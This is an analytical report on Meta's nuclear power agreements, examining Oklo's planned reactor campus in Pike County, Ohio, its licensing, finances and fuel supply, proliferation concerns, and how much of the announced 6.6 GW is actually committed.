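Oklo wrote in its annual report that it had not "entered into any binding power purchase agreement with any customer". It filed the report ten weeks after signing with Meta, which it listed among its "prospective customers". Oklo's brochure *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio* gave local residents a different impression. It describes "a long-term clean energy agreement" and names Meta as the customer.

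Both descriptions could be accurate. Meta may be bound to prepay for some things without having agreed how much electricity it will buy, for how long and at what price. Oklo and Meta do not appear to have signed a power contract since. In November 2026 Scott still called a power agreement with Meta a "potential deal".

It is also unclear how Meta could withdraw. Oklo warned investors that customers might back out of non-binding agreements if their priorities or finances changed, and that even a signed power purchase agreement might let a customer cancel or renegotiate, or make Oklo pay penalties for late delivery. Oklo might then have to stop its licensing work for a site and lose what it had spent. These warnings cover all its customers, and Oklo did not say which apply to Meta.

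Meta's commitment still looks firmer than most of the others Oklo has announced. The data center company Switch signed a "master power agreement" for 12 GW, ten times the size of the Ohio campus, but Oklo says such agreements may be non-binding. Oklo also has non-binding letters of intent from the data center companies Equinix and Prometheus Hyperscale (unrelated to Meta's Prometheus cluster) and the oil producer Diamondback Energy. Of these, Equinix's deal is the closest to Meta's because Equinix prepaid $25 million in 2024.

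### The Aurora reactor

The Aurora is a fast reactor cooled by sodium, like Natrium, and it also uses metal fuel instead of the ceramic uranium oxide pellets used in most power reactors. Metal conducts heat much better than oxide, so the middle of the fuel stays cooler and there is less stored heat to remove if the cooling fails. Metal fuel also expands as it warms, which helps slow the reaction. But it melts at a much lower temperature than oxide, and it swells during use, so designers have to leave room for it inside the fuel rods.

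Much of the evidence for this design comes from EBR-II, the experimental reactor in Idaho whose operators cut power to the coolant pumps in 1986. TerraPower also draws on that work, but Oklo has a more direct connection because the DOE has awarded it five metric tons of fuel material recovered from EBR-II for its first Aurora. EBR-II produced about 20 MW of electricity, so a 75 MW Aurora would have less than four times its output, a smaller increase than Natrium's. However, EBR-II was a government test reactor, and its record does not show whether a private company could run such a plant at a profit.

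Oklo has changed the Aurora's size several times. It began talks with the NRC in 2016 about a 1.5 MW reactor, later planned a 15 MW one, and then moved to 75 MW. In its annual report, it also mentioned versions of 100 MW or more. A larger core holds more fuel and gives off more heat after a shutdown, so engineers have to redo much of the safety analysis with each increase. Oklo would need to settle on one size to gain much from building 16 reactors.

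A campus of small reactors has some advantages for a data center owner. Refueling one of the 16 reactors cuts the campus's output by only about 6%, whereas refueling Perry stops all of its output. The first reactors can also bring in revenue while crews build the rest.

But a large reactor spreads the cost of its guards, operators and technicians over more electricity. In its brochure Oklo expects around 35 permanent jobs at each Aurora and another 40 to 50 for every eight reactors. For the full campus that makes

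(16 × 35) + (2 × 40 to 50) = 640 to 660 jobs.

A single large conventional reactor with about the same output typically employs 500 to 800 people, so Oklo's own estimate implies that the campus would save little or no labor.

### Who carries the cost of building

Reactor companies usually sell or license their designs to utilities, which build and run the plants. Oklo wants to build, own and operate its reactors and sell the electricity. It argues that this will be easier for customers, and that a company that runs its own plants for decades has good reason to design them for low operating costs. It would also apply what it learns from each project to the next.

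However, Oklo has to find the money for construction. It acknowledged in its annual report that its business model "exposes us directly to the costs of building, owning, and operating" the plants. If the first reactors cost more than planned, Oklo would have to cover the difference unless its contract with Meta allowed it to raise the price. This arrangement protects Meta from overruns only while Oklo can afford to keep building, and Oklo, a small company with almost no income, is less able to absorb them than a large utility.

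On an August earnings call, DeWitte suggested that outside investors could fund a larger share of the plants, reducing how much Oklo must invest per megawatt (Oklo, 2026). Wind and solar developers often raise money this way, but their lenders usually want a proven technology and a signed contract with a buyer, and Oklo does not yet have either for the Aurora.

### The NRC's refusal, and the route through the DOE

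In March 2020 Oklo became the first advanced reactor developer to apply to the NRC for a combined construction and operating license. The application was for the 1.5 MW version, at a site in Idaho. The NRC denied it in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant mattered for safety, but the agency did not find the design unsafe.

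By March 2026 Oklo had not submitted a new application. In July 2025 it had finished a first "readiness assessment", in which NRC staff looked at its draft material on the site and the environment and found no significant gaps. In August 2025 the NRC accepted for review a report on the design criteria for Oklo's reactors. Both steps should help a later application, but neither permits Oklo to build anything.

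For its first Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oklo is meanwhile seeking authorization from the DOE instead. In August 2025 the department admitted the reactor to its Reactor Pilot Program, which has several stages:

1. It signs an agreement that brings the project under the department's authority.
2. The DOE approves a "nuclear safety design agreement", which sets the safety rules for the project.
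3. The DOE approves a preliminary safety analysis, after which Oklo may start assembling the plant.
4. The DOE approves the final safety analysis.
5. The department checks that the plant and its staff are ready, and allows the reactor to start.

Oklo had completed the first two by early 2026. The DOE approved the preliminary analysis in June, which caused some confusion about Ohio. Hoodline's *Meta's Big Nuclear Bet Inches Toward Pike County Reality After DOE Greenlight* (2026) correctly explained that the approval was for the Idaho plant, but its headline could easily suggest that the department had approved something in Pike County.

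The same could happen with the clearance the DOE gave Oklo on 11 November 2026, a day before the company announced its fuel contracts for Ohio. *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Secures DOE Clearance And Fuel Deal* (Prior, 2026) covers both events together. The clearance was for Groves-1, a reactor in Texas for testing ways to make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry. Groves-1 sits in an open pool of water, uses ordinary low-enriched fuel and produces almost no power. It started a chain reaction 11 months after groundbreaking, according to SentiSense's *Oklo Posts First Quarterly Revenue, Stock Rises After Revenue Beat*. Oklo has shown it can manage a small nuclear project and get it through the DOE's process quickly, but Groves-1 gives it no experience with sodium, metal fuel or a turbine.

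| Project | Regulator | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Groves-1, Texas | DOE | Cleared for unrestricted operation in November 2026 |
| First Aurora, Idaho | DOE | Preliminary safety analysis approved in June 2026; final analysis and start-up approval still to come |
| Auroras for Meta, Pike County | NRC | No license application announced |

**None of these approvals allows Oklo to build a reactor in Ohio.** A commercial plant there needs an NRC license, and Oklo listed no application or approval for the campus in its July fact sheet. Oklo can reuse much of the design work and operating data from Idaho, but it needs new site studies. The campus will also need state approval and a connection to PJM's high-voltage lines.

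### Whether 2030 is still realistic

In January 2026, Oklo said it would begin pre-construction work and site characterization that year. Site characterization means drilling and surveying to study the ground, and a license application depends on the results. In the July fact sheet, Oklo still gave 2026 as the start year.

An investor report in August put pre-construction in 2027 and groundbreaking in 2028. Oklo has not confirmed these later dates in the fact sheet or in its November announcement about fuel. In that announcement, Oklo called the campus "planned", reported no work at the site, and repeated its 1.2 GW target without mentioning 2030 or 2034. This is only a weak sign of delay, because a press release about fuel need not include a construction schedule. But with less than a month of 2026 left, Oklo has given little indication that the work due this year is under way.

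The later dates fit Oklo's progress on licensing better. If Oklo applied for a license for Ohio in early 2027 and the NRC kept to the 18-month limit in President Trump's order, the license would arrive in the second half of 2028. Oklo would then have about two years to build and test its first two reactors before the end of 2030. Its Idaho schedule is longer. Oklo broke ground there in September 2025 and plans to finish in 2028. At that pace, an Ohio project started in 2028 would be ready in about 2031.

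The Idaho schedule has slipped. In 2024 Oklo was aiming to have the reactor running in 2027. TIKR's *Oklo Stock Flat As Nuclear Tech Firm Reports Annual Loss* reported a more recent target of producing nuclear heat in 2028, and management attributed the delay to building the first plant of its kind. A reactor can produce heat for some time before its plant sells electricity, so full operation may come later.

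Problems with pumps, welding or refueling at Oklo's Idaho plant could force changes to the Ohio reactors for Meta. Oklo will probably miss its 2030 target if it waits for the Idaho results, but if it starts building in Ohio first, it may repeat the same mistakes in at least two reactors and possibly all 16.

The schedule becomes even more demanding after 2030, when Oklo would have to complete the remaining 14 reactors in four years, an average of one every three and a half months. Factory production could make that possible, but Oklo has no manufacturing plants and will rely on suppliers that have not yet made the reactor parts in quantity.

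### Oklo's $3.1 billion

Oklo had $3.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, after raising $2.3 billion from new shares in the previous nine months. In that period it spent $110.9 million on operations and $280.9 million on plants and equipment, according to Prior. At that rate the money would last about six years.

Oklo's spending is rising faster than it planned. In March it expected to use $80 million to $100 million for operations in 2026 and $350 million to $450 million for investments. By November its forecast was $120 million to $150 million for operations and $400 million to $500 million for plants and equipment. dpa-AFX's *Oklo Inc. Q3 Loss Climbs* (2026) put Oklo's third-quarter loss at $41.75 million, up from $29.72 million a year earlier.

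Oklo reported its first quarterly revenue this year, none of it from selling power. DeWitte had told investors in March to expect the company's first income from an Idaho laboratory that processes isotopes. Analysts project revenue of $39.2 million for 2028, less than one Aurora would earn in a full year at $100 per MWh.

Construction will cost far more than Oklo is spending now. Scott cited a projection that the company will use up $6.3 billion between 2026 and 2030. Oklo had spent $392 million of that by September and still held $3.13 billion, which leaves a funding gap of about $2.8 billion. The headline gives the gap as the full $6.3 billion.

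The full campus could cost more than that. BloombergNEF estimates that Oklo's 1.2 GW and TerraPower's first 690 MW will together cost over $14 billion. Dividing that in proportion to capacity gives nearly $9 billion for Pike County, almost three times what Oklo has. The split is crude because the designs differ, and Oklo has not published a construction cost even for its first Aurora in Idaho.

Eric Stine, an analyst at the investment bank Craig-Hallum, cut his target for Oklo's share price from $53 to $27 in November because he doubted that the company had enough capital. H.C. Wainwright, another investment bank, kept a target of $90, partly because it thought a power agreement like the one Oklo hopes to sign with Meta could transform Oklo's finances. Each target depends largely on whether the bank expects Oklo to sign that agreement.

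Selling more shares has become a costly way to fill the gap. In January 2026 Oklo raised $1.2 billion by selling 12.4 million shares at an average of almost $97. By November the price had fallen to about $26, according to Scott. Raising the same amount at that price would mean selling 46 million shares, which would leave existing owners with a much smaller part of the company.

Oklo responds to doubts about cost by saying that its first plants are unusually expensive. It is adding equipment to the Idaho reactor to test the fuel and core, which later plants will not need, and it expects "substantial cost reductions" afterward. That is reasonable for the testing equipment, but until someone has built one of these plants, it is harder to predict how much the rest will come down in price.

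### Sam Altman and Chris Wright

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chaired Oklo's board for about ten years. He also helped set up AltC, the listed company Oklo merged with in May 2024 to go public. He stepped down as chair in April 2025, saying this would make it easier for Oklo to work with OpenAI and other AI companies. Seven months later, Deep News' *Oklo, Backed by Altman, Gains Approval for New Fuel Facility* (2025) still introduced Oklo to investors through its connection with him. Altman is also a large shareholder, so Meta is helping to finance a company partly owned by the head of one of its main AI competitors.

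Oklo's connection to Energy Secretary Chris Wright raises a different concern. Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office in February 2025, and he had run Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company that had invested in Oklo. Six months later, his department chose 11 projects for the Reactor Pilot Program. Three belonged to Oklo and its isotope subsidiary, Atomic Alchemy, while every other company had one. The department also regulates Oklo's Idaho reactor, so it now decides whether Oklo may start it.

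None of this proves that Oklo received special treatment. The DOE gave it a permit to use the Idaho site in 2019 and awarded it the EBR-II fuel in 2020, years before Wright took office, and TerraPower has received far more federal money without a similar connection. The license Oklo needs in Ohio must also come from the NRC rather than Wright's department, though the administration has pressed the NRC to work faster for all developers.

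### Hopes and fears in Pike County

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County enriched uranium for almost half a century, at first for nuclear weapons and later also for power reactors. It stopped in 2001, and the DOE is still cleaning up the 3,700-acre site. Kevin Shoemaker, SODI's lawyer, has worked for decades to bring other industries there. He said of the Meta agreement, "This is really the vision we always had" (Jarrell, 2026, *Meta’s nuclear strategy puts Ohio at forefront of data center power push*). He thought the project could transform the area and perhaps the whole state.

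Oklo has promised more than 700 construction jobs in each phase, plus permanent jobs and new tax revenue for schools and emergency services. Because it would add reactors in stages, it expects crews to stay for years instead of leaving after one large project. It also plans to favor Ohio contractors, work with local colleges and hold regular public meetings. These benefits depend on how many reactors Oklo builds. At its figure of 35 permanent jobs per reactor, the first two alone would provide about 70.

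Two clean energy advocates Jarrell interviewed also welcomed Meta's deals. Ryan Evans, who directs Chambers for Innovation and Clean Energy, liked that the electricity would go to the public grid instead of a single user. Shayna Fritz of the Ohio Conservative Energy Forum warned that new plants would not be enough without new transmission lines.

Some residents and watchdog groups want the project to move more slowly because they worry about contamination from the old plant, according to Hoodline, which produced its article with help from AI and drew on earlier local reporting. Former workers at the plant can claim federal compensation for illnesses linked to radiation. In 2019 a middle school in nearby Piketon closed after researchers found traces of enriched uranium in the building. The DOE, which owned the plant, said the levels it had measured in the area were far too low to threaten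 health.

The Auroras would work quite differently from an enrichment plant, but they would bring new radioactive material to a site where cleanup of the old contamination is unfinished. Used fuel could stay there for decades because the United States has no permanent place to put it. Oklo hopes to recycle used fuel at a facility it is planning in Tennessee. Until such a plant exists, the company will have to explain to Pike County how long the fuel from up to 16 reactors would remain there.

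## Where will the fuel for the new reactors come from?

Oklo's and TerraPower's reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) instead of the fuel that American nuclear plants use today. Only one small plant in the United States makes HALEU. In November 2026 Oklo signed contracts for enough to supply up to five reactors, but its supplier still has to build most of the equipment to produce it. TerraPower has arranged fuel for its first plant in Wyoming but has announced none specifically for Meta's units.

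### From natural uranium to a fuel rod

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share to as much as 5% for today's American reactors and to between 5% and 20% for HALEU, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DOE Allocates HALEU to 5 Advanced Reactor Developers*.

The richer fuel makes up for fast neutrons' lower chance of splitting an atom. It also makes a compact core possible by offsetting the larger share of neutrons that escape through the surface of a small core, which has more surface area relative to its volume.

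Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that easily turns into a gas. Centrifuges spin the gas very fast, so the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and the gas closer to the center becomes richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, each passing its richer gas to the next.

The amount of natural uranium this takes depends on how much uranium-235 stays behind in the waste. If the waste contains 0.25%, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 19.75% requires

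(19.75 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 42 kg

of natural uranium, compared with about 10 kg for fuel at 5%. But about four-fifths of the centrifuges' work goes into reaching the first 5%. A HALEU producer can therefore save a great deal of effort by starting with ordinary enriched uranium, if it can get enough.

A step called deconversion then turns the enriched gas into a solid, either uranium oxide or, for the Aurora and Natrium, uranium metal. A fuel factory makes the metal into rods. Oklo plans to use an alloy of uranium and zirconium, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

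### Russia's place in the market, and what America makes

Russia was the only commercial supplier of HALEU when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. After the invasion, TerraPower decided not to use Russian fuel "for business reasons and public acceptance reasons", Levesque told Power Magazine.

Both governments have since restricted the trade. Centrus Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026) explains that an American law has banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium since August 2024, although the DOE can grant waivers. The ban covers HALEU, which legally counts as low-enriched because it is enriched to less than 20%. In November 2024 Russia withdrew its state exporter's general license to ship enriched uranium to the United States, and has extended that measure to the end of 2027.

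Centrus, the American company that is meant to fill the gap, operates 16 centrifuges at Piketon in Pike County, next to Oklo's site. The DOE paid for this cascade to demonstrate HALEU production. It has been making about 900 kg a year, and Centrus put the total at more than 1,900 kg by mid-June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questioned whether Centrus had made 1,000 kg of that since June 2025. The total is plausible, because at its usual rate the cascade would make about 900 kg of that in a year.

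However, the 900 kg is the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which is about a third fluorine. The uranium alone comes to roughly 610 kg a year.

The DOE awarded Oklo five metric tons of recovered material for its first Aurora, which gives a rough idea of how much fuel a 75 MW reactor needs. At today's rate, Centrus would take about eight years to make that much. The table uses the same ratio of fuel to electrical output to estimate the needs of Meta's projects, and compares them with the 12 metric tons a year that Centrus plans to produce after its expansion.

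| Reactors | Estimated HALEU for first cores | Years of Centrus's planned output |
|---|---|---|
| Oklo's first two in Ohio | 10 tons | 0.8 |
| Oklo's full campus of 16 | 80 tons | 6.7 |
| TerraPower's first two for Meta | 46 tons | 3.8 |
| All eight TerraPower units | 184 tons | 15.3 |

The TerraPower estimates are probably too high, because a larger core loses fewer neutrons and so needs less fuel per megawatt. Even if they are twice the true figure, all of Meta's possible reactors would need about 172 tons of fuel to start up, or more than 14 years of Centrus's planned output. The reactors would then need more for refueling.

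### The DOE's awards and the expansion at Piketon

On 5 January 2026, four days before Meta announced its deals, the DOE awarded $2.7 billion for uranium enrichment. Nuclear News' *DOE awards $2.7B for HALEU and LEU enrichment* (2026) reported that Centrus and the startup General Matter would each get $900 million to develop HALEU production. French-owned Orano got the same amount for ordinary low-enriched uranium, which could also help because HALEU producers can use it as starting material.

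Centrus and the DOE settled the terms of the company's award in the summer. The final contract also gives the department options to buy up to $170 million of HALEU for its own needs. Centrus expects its first new capacity by 2029. Until then it will run the existing cascade commercially, but its chief executive, Amir Vexler, would not tell investors in November which customer would get the material, according to Hupp (2026), in *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

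The expansion is large compared with what Centrus has now. If 16 centrifuges make 900 kg a year, 12 metric tons would take about

(12,000 ÷ 900) × 16 ≈ 213 centrifuges.

Centrus would need many more centrifuges to make the ordinary enriched uranium that feeds them, unless it buys that uranium elsewhere. By early November it had finished one new centrifuge at its factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ahead of its year-end target. The company said it had secured all the suppliers it considers critical. It planned to give investors more detail about the pace of manufacturing on 7 December.

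Money is a smaller problem for now. Centrus had about $1.9 billion in cash at the end of June, and customers' prepayments will add to it. Customers have also committed to buying $5.4 billion of enriched uranium from the new capacity, though Centrus describes these commitments as contingent.

Oklo will have to share Centrus's output with other reactor developers. Nuclear News' *Centrus, X-energy sign enrichment contract as TRISO-X expands TX-1 campus* (2026) reported an August contract with X-energy, which is developing a gas-cooled reactor. World Nuclear News' *Centrus to supply Radiant with microreactor fuel* (2026) and *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reported September contracts with Radiant and Antares, two makers of much smaller reactors. X-energy and Antares are also paying in advance. The companies have not disclosed which customer Centrus will supply first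 if the new centrifuges are late.

Vexler told investors that Centrus was still focused less on HALEU than on ordinary fuel for existing power plants, which accounts for most of its enrichment orders. He said reactor developers were making firmer commitments, but he had not seen them bring their demand forward enough to change the planned expansion.

### What Oklo has bought

Oklo and Centrus announced a non-binding letter of intent on 18 June 2026 for Oklo to buy nuclear fuel from Centrus. Centrus Energy's *Oklo, Centrus Sign Letter of Intent to Purchase Nuclear Fuel* (2026) described enough HALEU for up to five Aurora reactors "for multiple years", with deliveries from 2029 and possible prepayments.

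On 12 November the companies announced definitive contracts. The quantity and the 2029 start stayed the same, but the deal now includes the prepayments. Oklo called them "meaningful" but did not disclose an amount, a price or a delivery schedule. Oklo's payments will help Centrus build its new capacity, and Meta's prepayment supports Oklo's purchase, so Meta is indirectly helping to pay for an enrichment plant as well as reactors.

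Five reactors of 75 MW would have a capacity of

5 × 75 MW = 375 MW,

or about 31% of the 1.2 GW campus. This is the most the contracts could cover in Ohio, and the real share may be lower. In June the companies described all five reactors as part of the campus, and World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) still reported it that way in November. But Oklo's November announcement also sets aside some of the fuel for Auroras elsewhere and for refueling the first one in Idaho. Oklo has promised only that the contracts cover the first phase in Ohio, which is two reactors, or 150 MW.

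**Deconversion is a gap in this chain**, because Centrus's product is a gas and the Aurora needs metal. In March 2026, Oklo and Centrus agreed to discuss a joint deconversion plant at Piketon, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo, Centrus collaborate on HALEU deconversion-enrichment initiative* (2026). They argued that a shared plant would make shipping cheaper and spare each fuel factory from building its own. They did not mention the joint plant when they announced the fuel contracts in November. Oklo could turn to another company, since the DOE chose six in 2024 to provide deconversion services, Power Magazine reported, but a DOE contract doesn't mean that a company already has a working plant.

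Fabrication is further along. Oklo is converting a building at Idaho National Laboratory into a fuel factory, where it expects to make the first rods in late 2027 or early 2028. Nuclear Engineering International expects the HALEU from Piketon to go to this factory and return to Ohio as finished fuel. The DOE is authorizing the factory under a special process that applies partly because the first core will use government-owned material. Making fuel for a commercial plant in Ohio may therefore require further approvals.

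If the first HALEU arrives in 2029, Oklo will have only one to two years to turn it into metal, make the rods and load them into a reactor before the end of 2030. The 2029 date depends on centrifuges that Centrus has yet to build.

### TerraPower's supply for Kemmerer

TerraPower's main supplier is ASP Isotopes, which plans to build an enrichment plant at Pelindaba, a nuclear research center in South Africa. Nuclear News' *TerraPower and ASP Isotopes agree on loan and HALEU supply terms* (2025) described two supply agreements, one for the first fuel at Kemmerer and the other for up to 150 metric tons between 2028 and 2037. TerraPower also conditionally committed to lend ASP Isotopes part of the construction cost.

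In May 2025 ASP Isotopes expected to begin production in 2027 and eventually make about 15 metric tons a year. It still needed permits and more money, and it had to choose between centrifuges and its own laser method. No laser plant had yet produced enriched uranium for the commercial market. Levesque said in 2026 that ASP Isotopes was "progressing" and would support TerraPower's schedule, but TerraPower had invested in the company.

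The later steps in TerraPower's fuel supply look more settled than Oklo's. The French company Framatome has produced the first small disks of uranium metal on a pilot line in Richland, Washington. TerraPower plans to make the finished fuel at a factory in Wilmington, North Carolina (TerraPower, 2024). It has also signed an agreement with Centrus on HALEU production and is looking into using uranium mined in Wyoming.

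The DOE could provide some of the fuel if deliveries from South Africa are late. In 2025 it chose TerraPower as one of the first five companies to receive HALEU from government material, and it planned to give developers a total of 21 metric tons by mid-2026. But others want this fuel too. In July 2026 the department conditionally committed to supply Radiant and NASA, which would use the fuel in a spacecraft reactor, according to Nuclear News' *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026).

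None of these arrangements mentions Meta's reactors. The 150 tons could in principle fuel some of them, since the contract runs well past 2032, the earliest date for the first pair. But Kemmerer will need part of that fuel, and TerraPower wants to sell reactors to other customers.

### Oklo's other sources of fuel

Oklo is looking for fuel that does not depend on new enrichment plants. The recovered fuel from EBR-II is the only such supply it has secured, and that will go into the Idaho reactor.

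Oklo also hopes to use plutonium left over from the American weapons program, which can replace uranium-235 in a fast reactor. In May 2026 the DOE selected Oklo for negotiations under a program that could release about 20 metric tons. Pulse 2.0's *Oklo* describes the plutonium as possible "bridge fuel" until enrichment expands, but Oklo still needs a final agreement, an allocation of material and approved safeguards. It would also have to show regulators that its reactor is safe with a different fuel.

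Recycling is a longer-term option. Used fuel from ordinary reactors still contains uranium and plutonium, which Oklo wants to separate at a $1.68 billion plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The company has not finished designing the plant or obtained a license, so it can hardly count on recycled fuel for its first reactors in Ohio, although the plant might supply later ones.

### The risk of nuclear weapons

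International rules treat uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched and suitable for weapons, though bomb designers prefer about 90%. HALEU can be enriched to just under 20%, which takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. A government that seized a stock of HALEU and had its own centrifuges could make weapons material much faster than if it started with ordinary reactor fuel.

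Some physicists also argue that a group could build a crude bomb from HALEU without enriching it further. It would take several hundred kilograms, and a reactor core like the Aurora's may contain several thousand. These physicists want lower enrichment limits, or security closer to what weapons material gets.

Supporters of HALEU reply that such a bomb would be very heavy and hard to build, and that thieves would have to steal a huge amount of metal from a guarded site. Research reactors have used uranium enriched to just under 20% for decades, often as a safer replacement for weapons-grade fuel. The NRC requires tighter security for HALEU at these enrichment levels than for ordinary fuel.

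The reply is fairly convincing for reactors in Ohio, because the United States already has nuclear weapons and the main danger there is theft. Experience with research reactors is less reassuring, since they use far less fuel than a power plant. The objection is also stronger when HALEU production spreads to countries without nuclear weapons. South Africa once built six bombs with uranium enriched next to Pelindaba, then dismantled them and accepted international inspections. Inspectors would have to watch any new enrichment plant in South Africa closely.

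Oklo's plutonium plans raise a more direct concern, because the material comes from a weapons program and needs no enrichment. Using it as fuel would reduce the stockpile and leave the remaining plutonium harder to use in a bomb. But workers would first have to move it out of storage, process it and ship it to reactors, and it could be stolen at any step. Oklo's planned recycling method keeps plutonium mixed with other elements, which makes it less attractive to thieves, although a government with the right equipment could still purify it.

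## How much of the 6.6 gigawatts is new, and how much is committed?

Meta's 6.6 GW includes two old plants that Meta has firmly agreed to buy from, six TerraPower reactors that it may never buy from, and all 16 reactors that Oklo hopes to build in Ohio. Oklo has ordered fuel for at most five reactors.

### Adding up the figure

| Part | Capacity | Share | State of the plant | What Meta has agreed |
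|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Davis-Besse | 2,176 MW | 33.1% | Running | To buy the output for 20 years |
| Uprates at Vistra's three plants | 433 MW | 6.6% | Planned for 2031 to 2034 | To buy the output for 20 years |
| First two Natrium units | 690 MW | 10.5% | No site announced | To fund early development |
| Up to six more Natrium units | 2,070 MW | 31.5% | No site announced | To hold rights to the energy |
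| Oklo's Pike County campus | 1,200 MW | 18.3% | No license application announced | To prepay for some power |
| Total | 6,569 MW | 100% | | |

Meta (2026) rounded the six optional Natrium units up to 2.1 GW and all eight to 2.8 GW. Eight 345 MW units make 2,760 MW, so the rounding adds 40 MW, but the deals' total is 6.6 GW either way. That total would fall to 6.5 GW if each unit delivered only 336 MW, the figure the NRC's advisory committee gave for the Kemmerer plant.

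About a third of the 6.6 gigawatts comes from reactors that are already running, 7% would come from improving existing reactors, and 60% would come from new ones. Meta has contracts with Vistra to buy the power from the existing reactors, including the improvements, which is about 40% of the total. Meta is also helping to develop the new reactors, but the companies have not disclosed any agreement for it to buy their output.

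Most of the new capacity in the 6.6 GW is therefore uncommitted. Only the 433 MW of uprates is under a purchase contract, and even that depends on conditions that could let one of the companies withdraw. The rest of the contracted power comes from existing capacity. Vistra's statement that "more than 15%" of its contracted capacity would be new is correct (433 ÷ 2,609 ≈ 16.6%), but it applies only to Vistra's deal.

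Both Ohio plants have licenses that run beyond 2035 and neither seemed close to shutting, so Meta's argument that keeping an old plant open is as good as adding a new one makes little difference to a figure for that year.

### What "up to", "rights" and "support" promise

Meta used more definite language for the Vistra purchase than for the TerraPower and Oklo deals. It said it "will purchase" more than 2.1 GW from the two Ohio plants. For the new reactors, it described units "capable of generating up to 690 MW", "up to six other" units and a campus that "may come online as early as 2030".

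**"Up to" sets a maximum and no minimum.** The total reaches 6.6 GW only if every part reaches its own maximum. If TerraPower built its first two units for Meta and Oklo finished its first phase of 150 MW, but neither went further, the total would be

2,609 + 690 + 150 = 3,449 MW,

or 53% of the announced figure. Both developers would then have done something no American company has done for decades, and nobody could say that Meta had broken a promise.

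**"Rights" to energy can mean several things in a power contract.** An option lets the buyer take the electricity at a price or formula agreed in advance. A right of first offer only requires the seller to approach this buyer before anyone else. A right of first refusal lets the buyer match another customer's bid. Meta and TerraPower have not said which kind Meta has. An option at a fixed price could be very valuable to Meta if electricity became more expensive, while the other two would give it little more than priority over other buyers. The holder of any of these rights can normally decline to use it.

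Such rights are still useful to TerraPower, which can show lenders and suppliers that a rich customer may want a series of identical reactors. But TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, called the deal a "historic multi-unit delivery agreement" in the company's announcement, which goes further than the published terms, because the companies have published target dates for delivery but no obligation to deliver.

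Meta used "support", the broadest of the three words, for the whole 6.6 GW. At Perry and Davis-Besse, it means paying for electricity for 20 years, probably more than $1 billion a year before any resale. For the first two Natrium units, it means funding early development, which Meta could do in full even if TerraPower never built a reactor.

Oklo's deal is in between, because Meta is prepaying and could lose money if the reactors never run. In January Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, described a "funding commitment in support of early procurement and development activity". In November Oklo wrote of "Meta's committed demand for clean energy", which sounds like a commitment to buy the power. Neither company has announced a power purchase agreement that would justify that wording.

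### How much electricity to expect

Capacity is a poor measure of how much electricity Meta would get in a given year, because the plants start at different times. The table below shows estimates of the yearly energy, first if every company meets its target dates and then if only Vistra delivers.

Both estimates assume that every plant reaches the 2025 US average capacity factor of 91%, and that each new unit or uprate runs for the whole year in which it is due. They also assume that Oklo's campus grows evenly from two reactors in 2030 to 16 in 2034, which gives nine in 2032. Vistra plans to finish Perry's uprate in 2031 and one more in 2032. It has not said which reactor comes second, so the estimate uses 75 MW, about the average uprate for the other three reactors.

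| Year | Every target date met | Only Vistra delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2,176 MW, 17.3 TWh | 2,176 MW, 17.3 TWh |
| 2032 | 3,829 MW, 30.5 TWh | 2,464 MW, 19.6 TWh |
| 2035 | 6,569 MW, 52.4 TWh | 2,609 MW, 20.8 TWh |

In 2028 the two cases are the same, and all the electricity comes from reactors that were running before Meta signed. By 2035 they differ by 31.6 TWh a year, about five times what a 1 GW cluster like Prometheus might use.

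The gap is wider for new electricity alone. The deals will add 35 TWh a year by 2035 if every project succeeds, but 3.5 TWh if only the uprates do. If the uprates, two Natrium units and Oklo's first two reactors succeed, the total would be about 10 TWh.

The figures in the first column are optimistic even if the companies meet their dates, because new designs often run poorly at first while operators find and fix faults. At a capacity factor of 70%, the new reactors would make 24.3 TWh in 2035 instead of 31.6 TWh. The figures in the Vistra column are much more reliable because they depend mainly on reactors with decades of operating history, although a long shutdown at Davis-Besse or Perry would still cut a large share of a year's supply.

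### Meta against Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Meta said its deals with Vistra, TerraPower, Oklo and Constellation made it "one of the most significant corporate purchasers of nuclear energy in American history". But technology companies only began signing large nuclear contracts in 2024, and *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta just inked a 20-year deal* (O'Brien, 2025) noted that Meta's Clinton deal followed similar moves by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

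Microsoft has the simplest position of the three. It agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the 835 MW reactor that Constellation is restarting at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center.

Amazon has bought more. After regulators blocked its plan to draw more power directly from the Susquehanna plant, it signed a new contract in 2025 with Talen, the plant's owner, for up to 1,920 MW delivered through the grid. It is also buying 1,200 MW from Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas, with deliveries starting in late 2027 and reaching the full amount by 2032, according to World Nuclear News. On 30 September 2026 Constellation announced a 20-year agreement with Amazon that supports a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Amazon has also invested in the reactor developer X-energy, and the two companies want to bring more than 5 GW of new reactors online by 2039.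 The first project, in Washington State, would start with four units totaling 320 MW.

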